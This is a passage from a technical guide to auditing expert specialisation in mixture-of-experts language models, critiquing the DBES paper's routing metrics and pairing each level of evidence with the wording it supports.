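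**Step 6.** This layer multiplies each expert's output by its original router score. When chosen for code tokens, experts 1 to 4 have average scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives them 34, 28, 22 and 16 per cent of the gate mass. The layer therefore scales down expert 4's output on code the most. The auditor then reroutes expert 1's tokens in new code documents. Sending them to expert 2 raises the prediction loss by 0.02 nats per token, but sending them to expert 4 raises it by 0.30. Sending expert 4's prose tokens to expert 1 raises the loss by 0.25.

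The first reading was wrong on both counts, because the router prefers some experts for code and experts 1 and 4 are not interchangeable. Experts 1 and 2 are nearly interchangeable on these code tokens.

### How DBES compares with this procedure

In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer ready-made measures of specialisation. They tested three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 on nine collections of text from seven domains, including medicine, law and code. They conclude that the Qwen models have separate groups of experts for different domains, whereas DeepSeek and GLM spread the work more widely.

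DBES calculates loads within domains, which is an improvement on one overall table. But its main measure, Routing Specialization, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between expert load within a domain and a uniform split. This divergence equals log E minus the load entropy within the domain, so any uneven load raises it, whether or not the domains differ. If four experts had loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent in every domain, each domain would still score 0.11 nats.

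A short calculation separates the two effects. Averaged over domains, using their shares of the assignments as weights, the score is

$$\sum_d w_d\, D_{KL}(f_{\cdot|d}\,\|\,u) = I(X;D) + D_{KL}(f\,\|\,u)$$

where u is the uniform split. The first term on the right is the routing mutual information, and the second is the unevenness of the overall load. An auditor with the routing log can subtract the second term, layer by layer, and keep the first.

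Domain Isolation does compare domains with each other, as one minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's loads and those of the other domains. Neither it nor Routing Specialization has a baseline from shuffled documents. Two of the nine collections are medical and have nearly identical scores in every model. If their routing is also nearly identical, each lowers the other's isolation. In that case, leaving out the other medical collection would raise medical isolation for Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 0.57 to about 0.65.

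Two other measures have more serious problems:

- **Normalized Effective Rank** puts the loads of all layers into one table and treats expert 1 in every layer as the same column. Renumbering the experts in one layer leaves the model unchanged but can change the score. With two layers of two experts, loads of (1, 0) in both layers score 0.5. Swapping the labels in the second layer gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score 1.
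- **The Routing Stiffness Score** treats values near 0.00001 as a sign of specialisation. For one model, the score was 0.0000399 with 500 samples, 0.0000200 with 1,000 and 0.0000100 with 2,000. It halves whenever the sample doubles, so a larger sample can make any such router look more specialised.

The fifth measure is how often an expert stays active over several tokens in a row. Its chance baseline accounts for each expert's popularity but treats neighbouring tokens as independent. Text on one subject would therefore score above this baseline even if the router responded only to repeated words.

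The comparison between Qwen and DeepSeek also lacks steps 4 and 5. Averaged over the nine collections, Routing Specialization is 0.70 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.24 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose developers balanced the load differently from Qwen3's. That difference could explain part of the gap, and so could DeepSeek's shared expert. Wang, Lu and colleagues don't describe a run with the biases set to zero or any matched models, so their results don't show that the two families have different "strategies".

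The study fine-tuned a Qwen model to send medical and legal text to experts that its measures had picked out, rather than removing experts. Accuracy rose from 66 to 94.48 per cent. The study reports this as an absolute gain of 42.8 per cent, but the absolute gain is 28.5 percentage points and the relative gain is about 43 per cent. The training used about 4.5 billion tokens of text on the same subjects, which could have raised accuracy by itself. Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and with routing to randomly chosen experts would show whether the choice of experts mattered.

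DBES is most useful as a source of test texts and within-domain loads. Its scores need the corrections above before they can support conclusions about specialisation.

### Wording for each level of evidence

An auditor's conclusions should go no further than the steps completed. The wording below uses code and prose as examples:

| Evidence | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Overall load only | "On this corpus, the busiest expert's load was 4 per cent above the mean." |
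| Load within domains, no baseline | "In this sample, code and prose used the experts differently." |
| Information well above the shuffled-document baseline | "The router treats code and prose differently, by more than chance would explain." |
| Information close to the baseline | "With 400 documents and these labels, we found no difference in routing." |
| The difference remains within each token type | "Differences in token type do not fully explain the difference in routing." |
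| Biases set to zero | "The selection biases reduce the separation between code and prose in this model." |
| Matched models, several seeds | "In models of this design, stronger balancing during training reduced specialisation by domain." |
| Removal, with equally busy experts as controls | "The model relies on expert 1 for code more than on comparable experts." |
| Swapping | "Expert 4 cannot replace expert 1 on these code tokens." |
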